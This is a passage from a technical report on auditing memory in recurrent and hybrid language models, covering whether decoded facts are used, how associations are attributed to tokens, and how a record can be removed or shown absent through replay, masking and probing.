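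Removal experiments support the same conclusion. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval fell to 0%. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disabled just nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tasks that mainly require knowledge stayed at about 70%.

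Two differences may reconcile the complete failure of retrieval from recurrent states with the reads that Kale and colleagues found. First, Afendulev and colleagues scored only the words the models wrote, and a factor of 2.7 in the odds seldom changes those. Second, the models differ. Qwen3.5-9B ends with an attention layer, so it has no later recurrent layers where a read like those in Nemotron-H could take place.

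Recurrent states on their own also produced false memories. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether it contained "sleep", which it didn't. With only its recurrent states, Qwen3.5-4B said yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated absent words and 98% for words that were in the list. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. An auditor's candidate keys might likewise respond strongly to a text on a related subject, even if the text never mentions the candidate.

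### How training divides the work

Recurrent layers can retrieve facts when a task requires it. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall the value for one of 32 keys. They then corrupted the key in the prompt and restored one internal state at a time to see which restoration brought back the right answer. In Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, the short convolution joined the key to its value, and the recurrent memory only retrieved the result. In most of the successful models, this joining happened at the next key in the list instead of at the value, where an auditor might not look for the pair.

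Mamba failed to learn this task without the convolution, but the gated delta-rule models that Boesch and Wee trained could still answer most queries without it. Even Mamba doesn't always need the convolution. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, based on a simple grammar, in which a key and its value may be several tokens apart. On this task, the best Mamba model without a convolution scored 93.4%, and this time it formed the association at the value.

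In hybrids, recurrent and attention layers can compete during training to learn the same task. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with two Kimi Delta Attention layers and two attention layers to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 tokens. The recurrent layers learned to retrieve the digits first and did most of the retrieval from then on. The attention layers' contribution rose sharply when the researchers froze the recurrent layers during training, and it also rose when more of the training examples had the long gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that once one layer can retrieve, the remaining error is too small for the others to learn from. These models had only 3.6 million parameters, but they show that a hybrid's recurrent layers can become its main memory.

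In a larger model, training can also increase the use of the recurrent states. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on six sets of questions about texts. The model answered 30.2% correctly in normal operation, 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the text to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent states could. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the first two scores to 34.6% and 25.0%, but the third barely changed, at 5.0%. Adding a second training pass in which attention couldn't reach the text made the model rely more on its recurrent states and raised its normal accuracy by 3.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

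Their results also suggest that the model relies more on its recurrent states when the answer doesn't appear word for word in the text. Before fine-tuning, attention alone preserved 46% of the model's accuracy on those questions, compared with 63% when the answer did appear word for word.

### What a decoded fact means for an audit

These experiments could mean that the model queries its recurrent matrices for stored facts, or that the matrices mainly carry context that guides what the attention layers retrieve and how the model responds. In both cases, a later token reads the matrix with a query, but the result is a fact, such as Alice's location, under the first interpretation and something like the key named in a question under the second.

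The second interpretation has more support for current large hybrids. The factual reads in Nemotron-H-8B are specific and follow the key, so the first interpretation is right about some layers of some models. But such reads appeared in only four of the seven hybrids, were nearly absent for numbers, and rarely determined the answer. The first interpretation must be largely right for a model without attention, because it has no cache to retrieve from.

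Suppose an auditor decodes Alice's location from a snapshot. If the model queries the matrix for that fact, the fact can influence later output, and making the model forget it requires removing it from both the matrices and the caches. If the matrix is mainly a carrier, the copy there may have no influence, and deleting it wouldn't stop the model from answering from its cache. Instructions, personas and traces of the latest question would then deserve more of the auditor's attention than stored facts, because they have produced the strongest changes in behavior when recurrent states were exchanged.

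To claim that a model uses a decoded fact, the auditor needs to exchange facts of that kind in that particular model, since even Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and the model it came from gave different results. The exchange should cover all the layers that might contribute to the answer, and the auditor should record changes in the odds as well as in the final answer. The auditor should also exchange facts that the question doesn't ask about, to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the matrix.

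## Can an association be traced to its source token, or shown to be absent?

An auditor who has only a snapshot of the memory matrix can't trace an association to its source token or show that it is absent. Many different sets of writes produce the same matrix, so tracing an association to a token requires a write log or the original text. Absence is harder to establish because a record in the text can also change what the model writes at later tokens. The most reliable test so far is to run the model on the same text without the record and compare the resulting states.

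### Why a snapshot doesn't identify its writes

Suppose a matrix holds r items, so that S = V Kᵀ, with the values as the columns of V and the keys as the columns of K. Take any invertible r × r matrix R, and replace V with V R and K with K R⁻ᵀ, where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of R. The product doesn't change:

(V R)(K R⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = V R R⁻¹ Kᵀ = V Kᵀ = S

Every R therefore gives another list of r keys and values that fits the snapshot perfectly. Unless R only reorders or rescales the items, the new list contains different associations.

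In the additive two-item example, one such list comes from the singular vectors. A model that wrote the value (0.89, 0.89) under the key (0.89, 0.45), and then (0.45, −0.45) under (0.45, −0.89), would have produced the same S as the original items. Both keys have length 1, so the usual scaling of keys doesn't rule them out.

Any two keys that point along different lines will fit, because the auditor can always solve for values that reproduce S. The same is true of any 128 linearly independent keys in a head with 128-dimensional keys. So a list of 128 candidate keys that reproduces a snapshot exactly is no evidence that the model used them.

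The delta rule leaves even more freedom, because the matrix doesn't fix the order or the strengths of the writes either.

### What narrows the choice

If the auditor has a full set of correct, linearly independent keys, unbinding gives the only values (or residual values) that fit the matrix. When the model has read only a short text, the auditor can also test the keys themselves. Twenty keys can account for a matrix of rank 20 only if they span its row space, and 20 wrong keys would almost never do that.

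A limited list of possible values helps too. If the values in the two-item example must be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the auditor can reject the singular vectors and solve for the keys, which come out as k1 and k2. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (2014) studies a similar restriction, in which every entry of one factor is 0 or 1, and shows that if that factor is random, the factorization is unique with high probability.

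Even a complete list of values isn't enough to separate two writes of the same value, because S contains only the sum of their keys. For example, two keys of length 1 that lie 60 degrees to either side of k2 add up to k2, so storing (0, 1) under both gives the same matrix as storing it once under k2.

The model's weights tie each key to its value. In the first layer, the same four tokens determine both, so an alternative list of key-value pairs is valid only if some four-token phrase produces each pair. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ such phrases, far too many to try.

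Knowing the model's weights doesn't guarantee that a matrix can be traced to a single text. A 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits, while each token of an arbitrary text carries about 16.6 bits. Beyond about 15,800 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible matrices, so some texts must share a matrix. For all of Kimi K3's matrices together, the limit is about 105 million tokens, far more than the model accepts. A full snapshot therefore has enough bits to identify its text, but decay and rounding can still erase the differences between two texts.

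A second snapshot taken one token later reveals the write in between. Without decay, the two snapshots differ by the rank-one matrix u kᵀ, whose singular vectors give the directions of the residual value and the key, up to a shared sign. Some servers save such a series of snapshots during speculative decoding, when a model checks several guessed tokens at once and may have to discard some. According to *ReplaySSM* (2026), systems such as vLLM save a snapshot for every guessed token because a recurrent update can't be undone without a lot of computation.

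A write log removes the ambiguity, and some server software could supply a short one. *DeltaLog* (2026) describes a design that keeps an older copy of the matrix and a log of the most recent writes, then merges them later. For Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the log contains corrected (residual) values. An auditor could read the latest writes from the log, but not those the server had already merged.

### Two ways to divide a matrix among tokens

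With a full log, the auditor can calculate every token's contribution exactly, but first has to decide what counts as a contribution. The delta-rule matrix from the two-item example is the sum of three pieces:

S = v1 k1ᵀ + v2 k2ᵀ − 0.6 v1 k2ᵀ

The two forms derived earlier differ only in the third piece, the part of v1 that the second write erased. The residual form assigns this piece to token 2, where that write happened, while the surviving-value form assigns it to token 1, which supplied v1.

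The residual form gives what the model wrote to the matrix at a token, including what it removed from older items. The surviving-value form gives how much of a token's own value is left. This is also the change that would result from setting that value to zero while keeping all keys and gates the same.

An auditor may also ask how the matrix would differ if the model had skipped the write at a token entirely, again with the same later keys, values and gates. The difference is the token's residual term after all later erasures and decay. The table shows what each method assigns to the two tokens when the auditor reads with k1 or k2.

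| Method | Read with k1: token 1 | Read with k1: token 2 | Read with k2: token 1 | Read with k2: token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual form | (1, 0) | (−0.36, 0.6) | (0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 1) |
| Surviving-value form | (0.64, 0) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Skipping the write | (0.64, 0) | (−0.36, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 1) |

The actual reads are (0.64, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first two rows add up to them, but the last row doesn't, because it counts the erasure once for each token.

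The surviving-value form is usually better for tracing a fact to its source. It attributes the whole read with k2 to token 2, whereas the residual form includes a contribution from token 1 that token 2 then cancels. The residual form is more useful for finding the token where the model overwrote an older item. *PACE* (2026), a paper on storing these matrices at four bits per number, uses the residual form and calls the residual value the "delta value". An auditor who takes contributions from software should check which form the software uses.

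### The writing token may not be the source

Even a correct attribution identifies only the position where an association was written. The fact itself may have come from earlier tokens, because the key and value at that position already contain information from them. For example, most of the successful small Mamba models that Arora and colleagues trained joined a key to its value only at the next key in the list.

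Something similar happens in large pretrained models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* describes "gather" heads, which condense a stretch of text into its last token, in both transformers and recurrent models. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a list entry, "scallops:50", followed by a line break. A gather head moves information about both the word and the number to the line break. If a later layer then writes the pair to its memory matrix, the write log records the line break as the source.

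To find the words that supplied the fact, the auditor has to continue the attribution through the earlier layers to the input. This produces too many intermediate results to inspect one by one. *LaTIM* (2025), which develops such a method for Mamba, notes that one map of token contributions for each channel in each layer would mean 48 × 1,024 maps in a model with 370 million parameters.

### DeltaTrace

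*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for scoring how tokens affect a fixed response in Gated DeltaNet. The method runs the model twice, once on the original text and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. A token with a positive score supported the response, and one with a negative score worked against it.

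Ordinary gradients can't do this exactly, because they describe tiny changes and the replacement is large. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope between the two runs. If one quantity rose from 1 to 3 and the next rose from 2 to 10, the slope is 4, whatever happened in between. The method multiplies these slopes backward from the response to the input.

Products need an extra rule because both factors can change at once. Each factor's share of the product's change is its own change times the average of the other factor. For example, if a stored number rises from 1 to 4 while the gate that multiplies it rises from 0.5 to 1, the product rises from 0.5 to 4, a change of 3.5. The stored number's share is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and the gate's share is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which add up to 3.5.

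A Gated DeltaNet layer chains many such products: the decay, the read with the key, the correction, the write and the read with the query. Liang and colleagues calculate the shares for the whole chain twice, swapping which values come from the original run and which from the reference run, and average the two results. They pass this average back through every intermediate matrix to the values, keys and gates of each earlier token, and from there to the layers below.

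This division matches neither expansion of the matrix. If only the values differed between the two runs, the shares would follow the surviving-value form, because S is proportional to the values when the keys and gates are fixed. If instead only the write strength at token 2 differed, rising from 0 to 1, token 2 would receive the whole residual term, including the erasure. The scores always add up to the measured difference, but so would scores from other ways of splitting a product.

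Liang and colleagues tested the method on 1,243 examples in 13 tasks, using the transformer Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. The table compares the method with an earlier one, FlashTrace, on the hybrid. For the first three tasks, the score is the share of relevant tokens that appear in the top 10%. For the last task, it is the share of questions for which the method found every supporting sentence within 30% of the text.

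| Task on Qwen3.5-9B | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Follow a variable through 2 assignments | 67.8% | 94.2% |
| Answer a question from several facts (HotpotQA) | 58.3% | 95.8% |

They also replaced tokens with an end-of-sequence token, in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. This test somewhat favors DeltaTrace, which uses the same end-of-sequence token as its reference. The evidence-finding scores don't have this problem.

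The scores cover the whole model, which is the main limitation for an audit of memory matrices. They don't separate information that reached the response through the matrices from information that came through the attention caches, and in this hybrid the caches supply most retrieved facts. The method also needs the original text.

An auditor could adapt Liang and colleagues' method to a single association. The proof that the scores add up holds for any single number the model computes, so the auditor could replace the log-probability of a response with the inner product of a candidate value and a read from one head. The scores would then show which words in the text produced that read. Liang and colleagues don't report such a test.

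### When subtraction removes a record

To show that an item is absent, the auditor needs a baseline. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) uses the state that the same model would have built from the same text without the item, and calls it the never-stored state.

Associations are easy to remove from some memories. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) describes a small model with an additive memory, in which every byte has a fixed random vector and keys are combinations of these vectors. Removing a fact takes one subtraction. The model recalled stored facts about 82% of the time. After a fact was removed, its recall was 4.3%, close to the chance level of 3.8%, while recall of the other four facts stayed at 84%. Subtracting each fact in turn also identified the source of every byte that the model recalled correctly.

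Subtraction works there because later keys don't depend on the removed record. It fails in a delta-rule language model because later writes alter what the record left in the matrix, and because the record changes the keys, values and gates that the model computes for later tokens.

Ramesh's proof separates the two effects. With decay, a delta-rule write has the form

S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + b_t, where A_t = D_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) and b_t = β_t v_t k_tᵀ

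Let a plus sign mark the run with the record and a minus sign the run without it, and let Δ_t be the difference between their matrices, S⁺_t − S⁻_t. Subtracting one update from the other gives

Δ_t = Δ_{t−1} A⁺_t + F_t

F_t = S⁻_{t−1}(A⁺_t − A⁻_t) + (b⁺_t − b⁻_t)

The first term carries the existing difference through the new write. The second, which Ramesh calls forcing, is a new difference that arises because the model processed the same token differently. If an operator saves the difference right after the record is written, carries it through all later writes and subtracts it at the end, the result equals the state without the record only if the forcing terms, each carried through the writes after it, add up to zero.

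In the delta-rule example, let item 1 be the record. The saved difference is v1 k1ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Subtracting it unchanged from S gives the wrong result, [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]. The second write changes the difference to [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 0]], and subtracting that from S leaves exactly v2 k2ᵀ.

Now suppose that reading item 1 also changed the second token's value from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). The same correction then leaves [[0.12, 0.16], [0.6, 0.8]], and a read with k2 returns (0.2, 1). A trace of the record remains, but it is stored under k2, so querying with k1 would be the wrong way to look for it.

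Ramesh measured both effects in Kimi Linear, which has 20 KDA layers and 7 attention layers. When he held the later keys, values and gates fixed, the carried difference was correct to within 0.0006%. In the normal runs, the matrices with and without a record differed by a median of 30.8% right after the record and by 4.5% after another 4,096 tokens. Subtracting the carried difference at that point reduced the gap only to 4.4%, and subtracting the original, uncarried difference increased it to 27.5%.

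These figures suggest that after a few thousand tokens, most of a record's trace lies in what the model wrote at later tokens. An attribution that looks only at the record's own writes would miss that part. The first layer can be an exception because its inputs don't depend on the distant past. When its later inputs were identical, the first layer's correction was exact.

### Four ways to make a model forget

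An operator who receives a deletion request can tell the model to forget the record, hide the record's entries in the attention caches (masking), subtract the carried difference from the matrices (transport), or restore a snapshot from before the record and reprocess the text after it (replay). Ramesh compared these four methods on 40 artificial texts, each with three records to keep and one to delete, which contained a unique code.

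He first asked the model for the code. He then tested whether someone who already suspected a particular code could confirm it from the probabilities the model assigned to it after three fixed prompts. The AUC in the table is the chance that a text that had contained the record scores higher than one that never did, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses a threshold set on 40 other texts.

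| Response | Code repeated exactly | AUC | Texts flagged as having had the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 33 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Transport | 40 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Masking | 0 of 40 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Masking and transport | 0 of 40 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
| Replay | 0 of 40 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

The threshold also flagged 7.5% of the texts that never contained the record, so the detection rates in the last two rows are no higher than the false-alarm rate. The 30% for masking is uncertain because it comes from only 40 texts, and its interval runs from 5% to 50%.

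Transport alone had no visible effect because the model could still read the code from its attention caches. Masking stopped the model from repeating the code, but each token of the correct code was still about 1.6 times as likely, on average, as it would have been if the record had never existed. Someone with a good guess could therefore sometimes confirm it, though the test doesn't show that anyone could discover an unknown code.

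Adding transport to masking removed nearly all of this signal, so most of it must have passed through the memory matrices. But transport alone left about 70% of the original difference between the matrices. The size of a difference is therefore a poor measure of how much it reveals about a particular record.

Only replay restored the never-stored state. In all 80 texts, including those used to set the threshold, every number that Ramesh compared in the matrices, convolution buffers and attention caches was identical to its value in that state. All the responses preserved the model's answers about the other three records.

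Replay was also more efficient than transport. A snapshot of Kimi Linear's matrices and convolution buffers takes 41.4 MiB, whereas the log that transport needs grows by 481 KiB per token and is larger after 88 tokens. Transport took 9.4 milliseconds per token to carry the difference forward, while replay took 1.3 to process the text again. Replay takes longer for earlier records. In a text of 128 records, it took between no time for the last record and 6.7 seconds for the first. Saving a snapshot after every 16th record instead of every record reduced storage from 5.22 to 0.36 GiB and raised the average time from 3.5 to an estimated 3.9 seconds.

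If a later message quotes the record, replay processes the quotation again and the information returns. The operator has to find and remove such copies separately.

The problem also occurs in models other than Kimi Linear. In Qwen3.5-4B, transport left more than half of the original difference in the layers tested, while replay again matched exactly. Ramesh also found forcing in Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7.

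### Finding facts without a key

Besides testing candidate keys, one can train a classifier to find out what a state contains. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on samples of the state of Qwen3.5-2B, each containing 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.174%). They also replaced each number with the count of ones in its eight-bit version, a whole number from 0 to 8, which left very little of the original precision.

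The texts described invented people, each with a private condition, a secret word and three rules about how the model should respond to certain commands. Each of these five items had four possible values, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifiers trained on texts about 384 people and predicted the values for 128 others, described in texts with different wording. In two repetitions, they identified the condition 83.6% and 89.1% of the time and the secret word 43.0% and 33.6% of the time. Accuracy for the rules ranged from 35.2% to 50.0%.

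Some of this information survived later conversation. After 24 turns about public topics, the original classifier still identified the condition 42.2% of the time. As a control, Fu and colleagues kept the same conversation but replaced the condition and removed the rules. The classifier then gave the original answer only 21.1% of the time, so the public turns can't explain its success. For the response rules, the figures were 45.3% and 25.8%. A classifier retrained on later states might do better, because later tokens can change how the state represents a fact as well as erase it.

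The classifiers also worked for attributes that the text might not state. On texts by 300 synthetic authors, predictions of age from 8,192 unrounded numbers were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always predicting the median age.

To test whether the model uses this information, Fu and colleagues swapped matrices between texts that differed in one response rule, before the model read the command. They left the attention caches unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the odds moved toward the rule in the text that supplied the matrices, by a factor of about 6 on average. After 24 public turns, the factor was still about 5. This agrees with the earlier evidence that recurrent states carry instructions, but it doesn't show that the model uses the secret word in the same way.

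These classifiers can find traces that no candidate key would retrieve, including traces spread over many heads. But they need hundreds of labeled examples and a short list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for one unusual fact has neither. Chance-level performance also doesn't show that an association is absent, because the classifier may be too weak to detect it.

### What a failed query shows

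If a query with a candidate key returns nothing recognizable, this directly shows only that the head returns little of the expected value for that key. The item could still be stored under a different key, in another head, in an attention cache, or as a trace in the writes of later tokens.

A failed query is stronger evidence that the item is absent the more often the same query succeeds when the item is present. An auditor with the model's weights can measure this success rate by inserting a similar record into similar texts, at about the same distance from the end, then saving the snapshots and running the query on them. Repeating the test without the record gives the false-alarm rate.

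If a query detects 95% of inserted records and falsely reports 5% of absent ones, a failure to detect a record divides the odds that it is present by 19, because the chance of a failure is 5% with the record and 95% without it. In Ramesh's test on masked texts, the detection rate was 30% and the false-alarm rate 7.5%, so a failure lowers the odds by only about a quarter. An auditor who hasn't measured these rates can't tell how much a failure lowers the odds.

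A failed query is the strongest evidence of absence when the query is for an exact phrase, in the first layer, and in a head with slow decay and few stored items. If the text is short and its values are linearly independent, the row-space test described earlier can rule out a key completely.

To get a definite answer, the auditor needs the rest of the text. They run the model on it without the suspected record and compare every matrix, buffer and cache with the saved state. The software has to use the same precision and divide the text into the same blocks as the original run, because rounding can otherwise produce differences unrelated to the record. If the states match exactly, nothing the model computes from the saved state can depend on whether it read the record. The model may still have read it, since two texts can lead to the same state.
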